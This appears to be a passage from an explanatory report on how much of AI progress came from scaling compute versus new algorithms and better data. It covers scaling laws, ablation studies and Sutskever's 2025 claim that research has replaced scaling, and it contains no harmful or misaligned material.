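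Developers must also decide how to divide their compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured large networks. Under their rule, developers with 100 times as much compute should train a network 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the network and the text should grow about equally, each becoming about ten times as large for the same increase in compute. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after a model that DeepMind trained to test it.

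The two rules give very different plans for a budget of 10²³ FLOP, taking the Chinchilla rule as 20 tokens per parameter:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the irreducible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 220 billion | 75 billion | 0.43 |
| Chinchilla | 29 billion | 580 billion | 0.32 |

The last column comes from a formula that Hoffmann's team fitted to their own training runs, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

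loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For the Kaplan plan, the model-size term is only 0.06 and the text term is 0.37, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from a shortage of text. A developer who balanced model size and text could reach the same loss with about a seventh of the compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the same formula gives a reduction in compute by a factor of only about 1.2.

Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to details such as the small size of the networks his team used and the parameters the team didn't count. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that nobody corrected it for two years because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many large runs. The correction was an algorithmic idea because it changed the method, even though it left the network itself unchanged.

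### How the value of an idea depends on scale

Suppose an old method and a new one follow scaling laws with the same irreducible loss, with exponent α for the old one and β for the new one. They reach the same loss when

A × C₁^(−α) = B × C₂^(−β)

where C₁ is the old method's compute and C₂ the new method's, so the compute-equivalent gain is C₁/C₂. Solving for C₂ gives

C₂ = (B/A)^(1/β) × C₁^(α/β)

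and dividing C₁ by this gives

gain = (A/B)^(1/β) × C₁^(1 − α/β)

The first factor is a constant. If α and β are equal, the exponent of C₁ is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows as developers use more compute.

For example, let α be 0.06 and β be 0.08, so that 1 − α/β is 0.25, and let the two methods be equally good at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP with the old method uses 10,000 times as much compute as that, and 10,000^0.25 is 10, so the new method needs only 10¹⁹ FLOP to match it. For an old-method run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is 100. Someone who measured the gain at both sizes, a few years apart, would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms even if nobody had invented a new method in between.

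In terms of the new method's compute, C₂, the same gain grows as C₂^(β/α − 1).

### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and date, and attributed the improvement associated with the date to better methods. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. Later papers put the study's total efficiency gain for the period at 22,000-fold, which is what this rate gives over a little less than ten years.

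Image recognition also progressed quickly. According to research cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

Ho has since pointed out a weakness in the language estimate, which is that its formula assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any one date. If those with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can misattribute the effect of one to the other. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that progress might have been as much as nine times slower than estimated. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same assumption in its main estimate and leaves the alternative to future work.

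### Looking for the ideas one by one

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. In the latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they ran tests called ablations, training a small modern Transformer, replacing one part at a time with an older or simpler one, and measuring how much more compute the network then needed.

| Newer choice | Gain |
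|---|---|
| Rescaling the values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule that adjusts the step size for each parameter, instead of a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a way of marking each word's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a different function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Changing how the step size falls during training | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the separately estimated gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, gives 21.7, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of only 7.9. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the car it was built for, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

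They then added published estimates for three things they hadn't tested. These were mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, better data, and better ways of splitting text into tokens:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

This was still about 290 times too small to explain Ho's figure.

Most of the missing gain appeared when networks of different sizes were compared. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A Transformer with parts from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed how well it scaled.

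Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule improves efficiency 352-fold. Switching to the Chinchilla rule improves it another 3.7-fold, and everything else another 2.6-fold. Multiplied together before rounding, these give a total gain of 3,360-fold.

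They attribute 88 per cent of the total to the first two changes. Because the gains multiply, the share has to be worked out in logarithms:

log₁₀(352 × 3.7) / log₁₀(3,360) = 3.11 / 3.53 ≈ 0.88

The Transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent.

### A very long extrapolation

Gundlach's largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to compute budgets roughly 100,000 times larger. Small errors in the slopes can therefore change the total a lot. When the researchers kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP but made the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still accounted for most of the total in every case.

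The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. But Gundlach's team count mixture-of-experts networks as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, increasing with scale. If those studies are right, scale mattered even more than Gundlach's team estimate.

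Other papers give different totals because they used earlier versions of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a 6,930-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, with 2,700-fold from changes that depend on scale. Forethought gives 21,400-fold, but for 2017 to 2025, when training runs had become larger. The gain that does not depend on scale is 2.6-fold in both Tadepalli's figures and the latest version, or about 9 per cent a year over 11 years.

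Ideas contributed more than this 9 per cent a year, because the Transformer was an idea, and LSTMs trained with the same huge budgets would have been much worse. The experiments show that a few ideas produced most of the gains, and that companies got most of the benefit only by spending more. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they assume for hardware.

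Growth in compute may also have influenced which ideas researchers found. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found more ways to improve small training runs. We therefore can't infer from the slow progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing.

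### What made the best models better

Another approach is to compare models that companies actually released. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

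ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + company + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50 per cent. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. The period term measures progress that all developers shared, and the company term measures how well each developer uses its compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

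Between the first and last periods, shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds. To gain as much from scaling, a developer would need about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). Over the same time, the compute behind the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold.

The top model was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period, with a score of 30.2 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last, with 84.6 per cent. Mertens and colleagues divide the improvement as follows:

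| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 |
| The particular model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

More compute alone would thus have produced a larger improvement than the actual one. Mertens and colleagues say in summary that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

This may be too high, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute and the study relies on an outside estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the model no longer looks so oddly inefficient. When the team excluded the 16 models with outside estimates, scaling was still the main source of progress.

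The result also depends on using one slope for models of every size. In a separate regression on the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47, while shared progress added 0.80. By the study's method, that makes shared progress equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute, rather than 7.5-fold. The sample is small, and 50-fold is still far less than 5,000-fold, but larger models matter most at the frontier.

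Finally, the main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models because Mertens and colleagues had no data on the extra compute these models use to work through a problem before answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute during use, so a study that ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models misses much of the recent change.

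### Catching up for less

The answer from the same 809 models is very different if the measure is how little compute developers needed to match an older result. The first model to score at least 15 per cent, after a correction for guessing, used about 10²³ FLOP. Major developers later reached that score with a fiftieth of the compute. When smaller developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

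Aaron Scher made a similar comparison for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each of several levels of capability, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. His weighted average across levels was a 60-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold. He expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

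These lines often rest on only a few models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review of the evidence for the research group Epoch AI, Ho gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would give a saving of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

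Some of the apparent saving also comes from leaving out compute used to train other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, but researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. The small model's developers do save compute, but only because someone has already trained the large one. Later models may also score higher because developers have tuned them to popular tests, or because test questions have leaked into the training data.

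Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. His estimate includes post-training, which his 2024 paper did not, but he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### Better data

Ho finds it hard to explain his estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain each year by algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, should have been about a million times more efficient, yet the two have broadly similar designs. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge goes further and argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that compute doesn't explain.

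In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave only a 3.7-fold gain.

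The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would most improve a model.

Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gains therefore overlap, as they did in Gundlach's ablations.

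The advantage of better data may also shrink as models grow. Patel and Han point out that a small network can absorb only a little text and has to make the most of it, whereas a large one can also learn from poorer text. If its developers filter too strictly, they run out of text and have to repeat it. Research cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. That study used different tests, but its result fits this explanation.

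Recipes, by contrast, probably matter more than the 3.7-fold figure suggests. Many changes to model design made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A test on small models misses most of that benefit.

In early 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a small model called nanochat for $73 that matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 had cost about $43,000. Byrnes roughly breaks down the 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from more efficient software, and 8-fold from better data. Only the total comes from actual costs, and he stresses that he has no experience of training language models. If his estimates are right, better data was the largest factor, though no single factor was dramatic.

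Ho notes that models improved in the year before his review although training compute grew little. Better data can explain this improvement, but larger training runs can't, because a method that works better at scale brings no new benefit when the scale stays the same.

### Why the answers differ

One way to compare the estimates is to ask what share of progress each implies. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If better methods saved a factor of three each year, their share on a logarithmic scale was

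log 3 / (log 3 + log 4.1) ≈ 0.44

The same calculation for the other estimates gives:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Share from better methods and data |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains independent of scale, 2012–23 | 1.09 | 6% |
| Patel and Han, small models, 2019–25 | 1.57 | 24% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains, 2012–23 | 2.1 | 34% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–23 | about 3 | 44% |
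| Ho's best guess, recent models | 10 | 62% |
| Scher, 2023–25 | 16 to 60 | 66–74% |

For Mertens and colleagues, 7.5-fold shared progress against 5,000-fold growth in compute gives 19 per cent.

The last two rows of the table measure how quickly developers have recently caught up with existing models, often with those models' help. These rates can't apply to the whole period since 2012, because a tenfold gain every year from 2012 to 2023 would total 100 billion-fold, millions of times larger than even Ho's 2024 estimate. Mertens's 19 per cent measures improvement in the best available model, whose developers had no better model to copy.

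The two rows for Gundlach's team come from the same experiments and differ only in what counts as a gain from ideas. The choice of baseline can matter just as much. If developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year, its gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold.

New ideas seem to account for between a third and a little under half of AI's progress from 2012 to 2023. Most of that share came from the Transformer, whose value depended on growing budgets. The share may have risen since, but the recent figures are too uncertain to show by how much.

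Whether better data counts as an idea depends on how developers got it. Paying experts to write thousands of model answers is mainly a matter of money, like buying more chips. But most of the collections Patel and Han compared were selected from the same crawl of the web, so the 12-fold gain they measured came largely from better methods of choosing text.

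## The claim that research has replaced scaling, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Leaks to other news outlets described the same problem at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and some critics concluded that deep learning was hitting a wall. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, replied that pretraining was only one stage of training and that post-training was still bringing improvements.

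Returns could have weakened even if the scaling laws still held. With DeepMind's exponent of about 0.15, ten times as much compute reduces the avoidable error by only about 29 per cent. Reducing what remains by another 29 per cent takes a hundred times the original compute. A company could follow this curve exactly and still find a new model disappointing for its price. The companies didn't publish the relevant training runs, so outsiders couldn't check whether the largest had fallen short of the curve.

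### How reasoning models learn

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Longer reasoning takes more compute but generally produces better answers.

Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. A simple version works like this:

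1. The model attempts the same problem several times.
2. A checking program scores each attempt, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight fail, each counts for zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

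Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for the feedback it provides. In pretraining, a model learns from its prediction error on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens attempting a hard problem and receive a single score. Sutskever expects developers to add value functions, which estimate partway through how well an attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. He thinks reinforcement learning could achieve the same results without a value function, only more slowly. If so, the value function would provide a compute-equivalent gain, meaning an improvement that more compute could also provide.

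Little of this was new. Ronald Williams published a training rule of this kind in 1992, and DeepMind's Go programs combined reinforcement learning with search in the 2010s. Earlier researchers lacked a model that could sometimes solve a difficult problem in words, which large-scale pretraining later provided.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and described how it was trained. Reinforcement learning alone raised an experimental version's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek later reported that R1's extra training had taken about 147,000 hours of chip time, compared with about 2.8 million for the model it started from. Using 5 per cent more chip time for pretraining could not have brought a similar improvement.

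The first reasoning models therefore came more from a change of method than from a larger budget, although the method was mostly old and depended on an expensive pretrained model. Companies then scaled up the method. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had done reinforcement learning on the same scale as pretraining.

### Sutskever's three periods

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

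In Sutskever's account, researchers at first tried many things to see what worked. Then scaling laws and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, showed companies that they could improve their models by adding compute and data. Companies preferred to spend money this way because it was almost certain to produce a better model, whereas research might produce nothing. Everyone ended up doing the same thing, and Sutskever thinks the field now has more companies than ideas.

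Three days later, Sutskever clarified that existing methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). This is much weaker than the claim that scaling has ended. It rests on three premises, about data, returns and learning.

The premise about data is that pretraining will run out of text. Under the Chinchilla rule, 100 times as much compute calls for ten times as much text. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so a hundredfold increase in compute would call for about 360 trillion. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the world had only about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. But developers can also train models on text written by other models, or use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own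 attempts at a task. The shortage limits one kind of scaling, and Sutskever himself says companies have moved on to another.

Sutskever said that 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. With an exponent of 0.15, a hundredfold increase would roughly halve the avoidable error in pretraining. The formula doesn't show what a model with half the error could do, and nobody has yet run the experiment. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years, so his prediction couldn't be tested until about the autumn of 2028.

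Sutskever considers the premise about learning the most fundamental. He says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models are like the first. He also suspects that developers choose reinforcement-learning problems that resemble published tests. That could explain why a model can pass a very hard test but introduce a new bug when asked to fix one.

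A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but it can't have prepared them for programming, which they also learn from relatively few examples. He infers that people have a better way of learning, which AI researchers could in principle reproduce. He bases this argument on everyday observation and offers no measurements.

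His periods fit the history only loosely. In late 2024 he called the 2010s "the age of scaling", as CFG quotes him. Compute grew fast throughout what he now calls the first age of research, and both the Chinchilla rule and reasoning models appeared during his age of scaling. The dates describe what companies were most willing to pay for better than they describe where progress came from.

### The case for more scaling

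At about the same time, leading figures at other laboratories said that scaling was still working. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, wrote that Gemini 3 had improved on its predecessor by as much as any earlier version had, and that he saw no barrier to further progress. He credited better pretraining and post-training but did not say how much of the gain came from extra compute.

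Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in December 2025 that companies must scale current systems as far as they can. He thought scaling would be at least a key part of human-level AI and might be all of it, though he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that performance in reinforcement learning was rising steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training, as it had in pretraining.

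Hassabis and Sutskever are closer than they seem, since both expect scaling to bring improvement and both think something may be missing. They disagree more about what to fund next, and each has an interest in the answer. Google and Anthropic need to justify enormous spending on chips, while SSI needs investors to believe that a company with fewer chips can win with better ideas.

Amodei's claim is the easiest to test because it concerns a curve that a company can measure. But steady improvement with the logarithm of training means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. Sutskever could accept the curve and still think a different method would make better use of the same compute.

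### Capabilities and compute since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. Its trend, along with most of the figures below, comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the spending figures from Epoch AI's *Publications*:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Best ECI score, since September 2024 | 14 points |
| ECI scores of models without reasoning | 6 points |
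| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

AI progress did not stall after the reports of late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

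The newest models have continued the rise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. By mid-November, Epoch AI ranked two newer models at the top, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The gap between 14 and 6 points a year supports the view that a new training method mattered more than further scaling of the old one, but it probably overstates the new method's advantage. Once reasoning models were clearly better, developers had little reason to put their best work into models without reasoning, which may partly explain why those models improved slowly.

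The evidence on compute is harder to interpret. Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. This seems to conflict with fivefold growth a year, but that figure is a trend over the whole period since 2020, which can include a slow year. If compute grew fivefold a year for five years and then did not grow for one, the average would be 3.8-fold a year.

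Growth may also have resumed after Ho wrote. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's Mythos model cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. Training a model five times larger takes five times the compute on the same amount of text, or 25 times if the amount of text also grows fivefold. But Anthropic may also have charged more because customers were willing to pay more, so the price is weak evidence of the model's size.

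The companies' spending on compute grew. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, so if spending quadruples in a year, it buys roughly six times as much computing. However, much of this computing is used to run models for customers, as Sutskever pointed out about his rivals, so spending can grow rapidly even if training runs hardly grow.

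Some gains didn't come from larger training runs. Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including practice problems and simulated workplaces used to train models. Buying more practice problems is closer to scaling up than to finding a new idea.

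### Forecasts of a slowdown and of progress

In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) came to a conclusion similar to Sutskever's. AI100 is based at Stanford University and publishes a report on the state of the field every five years. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel's main findings were that scaling had produced the biggest advances in generative AI over the previous five years, but that limits in data and compute were moving the frontier towards reasoning and using more compute while a model is answering.

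Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel saw a shortage of new, high-quality data and thought compute for the leading models cost too much. The panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

Reasoning for longer also takes more compute, so the panel was partly predicting a move from one kind of scaling to another. The shortage of pretraining data is real, but spending on compute was still growing three- or fourfold a year at the two companies in the table, so if cost is a limit, it had not yet stopped them. The panel also had reason to be modest about forecasting. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the notice for a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, asks why AI insiders had underestimated how far scaling the Transformer would go.

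Forecasters made the same kind of mistake more recently. In March 2025 Todd had argued that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028. They were pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra compute while answering, and software that lets a model work as an agent by carrying out a long task with tools. Scoring his own and others' forecasts in October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that all four had kept working so far. The numerical forecasts were mostly too low:

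| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
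| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with formal validation still to come; hundreds of other open problems by October |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The forecast for 2054 comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by this point.

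Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Scores higher than he forecast are good evidence against a general slowdown, but they don't help much in identifying the cause, since new methods and larger budgets would both have raised scores.

The results in mathematics bear more directly on Sutskever's premise about learning. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new, but it turned out to be small. A model that had only memorised test techniques would not have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. However, mathematics is among the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers.

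In November 2026 Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, ordinary tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Sutskever had described the same combination of high scores and weaker practical work in the models of 2025. Epoch's tasks alone can't show that poor learning is the cause, because a model may also lack information that an employee picks up in the office.

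### Companies trying other methods

SSI is the most prominent company founded on Sutskever's view. It had raised $3 billion by November 2025 and planned to do research without selling products, at least at first. Sutskever declined to describe its approach because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

Patel asked how SSI could compete when OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that large companies divide their research among many projects, and that new ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64.

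Patel objected that the Transformer became famous only after it had worked at larger and larger sizes, and Sutskever agreed. This could be a problem for SSI. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a company that tests ideas only on small models could easily discard a similar idea. SSI has enough money to run fairly large tests and may avoid this, but it has less room for mistakes than its rivals.

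Other companies have been more open. Liquid AI, founded in 2023 by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released a family of small language models called LFM2 in 2025. Most of their layers use short convolutions, which combine only neighbouring tokens, instead of attention. The company reported that the models ran up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as others of similar size. That speed is useful for running small models on a phone, but it doesn't show that the design would beat a Transformer at the frontier.

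Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, which learn to predict what will happen in a scene rather than which word comes next. The main published evidence for this approach comes from his time at Meta, where in 2025 his team trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of video from robots. The model could then guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

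The 62 hours suggest that a model can learn a new skill from fairly little practice, which is what Sutskever wants. But the model had first trained on over a century of video, so the result supports a different kind of pretraining as much as it supports less pretraining.

### Which parts hold up

The evidence supports Sutskever's point that scaling the 2020 pretraining recipe could no longer fully explain the best models' progress. Reinforcement learning for reasoning brought faster improvement, and its first large gains took little compute. Existing methods also continued to bring improvements through 2026, as he had clarified they would.

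The claim that a new age of research has replaced an age of scaling has much less support. Once reasoning models worked, companies put more compute into reinforcement learning, bought more practice problems and let models reason for longer. No published result since his interview shows that a fundamentally different way of learning has overtaken these methods.

The remaining questions depend on figures that developers mostly keep private. Ho found too little public information about compute for post-training to estimate even its rate of growth. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes a widening gap between how fast AI is advancing and people's ability to measure and manage it. The following disclosures would help most:

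| Open question | What developers would need to publish |
|---|---|
| Have returns from pretraining fallen below the scaling laws? | The compute and loss of each pretraining run, including failed ones |
| How much of the gain came from reinforcement learning? | The same model's scores before and after it, with the compute used |
| Did reinforcement learning improve through scale or better methods? | Results from one method at several budgets, and from old and new methods at the same budget |
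| How much did better data contribute? | The amount and sources of data, and how much of it other models wrote |
| Do newer models generalise better? | Scores on skills left out of training, and how many examples each model needed to learn them |

Companies could answer part of this without giving away their methods. For example, if they published the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning, readers could tell whether Ho's year of little growth was real or whether the growth had moved to a stage he couldn't see.

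## Who produces the new ideas now

Sutskever was relying on his impression of the industry when he complained that AI companies had all ended up doing the same thing. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They argue that each breakthrough draws researchers away from other approaches and so uses up the variety of ideas that the next one needs. Meanwhile, AI companies have begun to hand part of the search for ideas to AI systems.

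### Attention narrowed after 2017

Lu and colleagues took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, those common in it but rare in others. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how unevenly papers were spread across these words. The coefficient is 0 if every word is equally common and close to 1 if a few words account for nearly everything. It stayed at about 0.26 for decades, then began to rise in 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and reached 0.33 within eight years. Over the same years, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 to more than 55 per cent.

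Researchers moved into AI too. Lu's team labelled each author each year as working in AI, systems or theory, depending on where most of their papers fell. They found 918,862 changes of label, 54 per cent of them into AI. The shift is less dramatic than these figures suggest, because someone who alternates between AI and systems changes label repeatedly, and half of those changes end in AI. The figures also cover the whole period since 1990. But at most 46 per cent of the moves can have been out of AI, so moves into AI outnumbered moves out.

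### Can nouns measure ideas?

Lu and colleagues tested whether ideas were running out by treating every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun becomes established when it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. It loses that status after three years without meeting the standard, but can regain it. The share of established nouns that were new rose after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, and fell back each time. The number of established nouns grew towards a ceiling in each period and then dropped below it, slightly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer.

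Nouns are easy to count consistently over 36 years, but they are a poor match for ideas. "Attention", "transformer" and "dropout" were ordinary nouns before AI researchers gave them new meanings, so the count probably misses three of the ideas behind modern AI. A product name, though, counts as an idea once enough papers mention it. Lu's team got similar results when they counted phrases, which helps to catch new meanings of old words but doesn't exclude product names.

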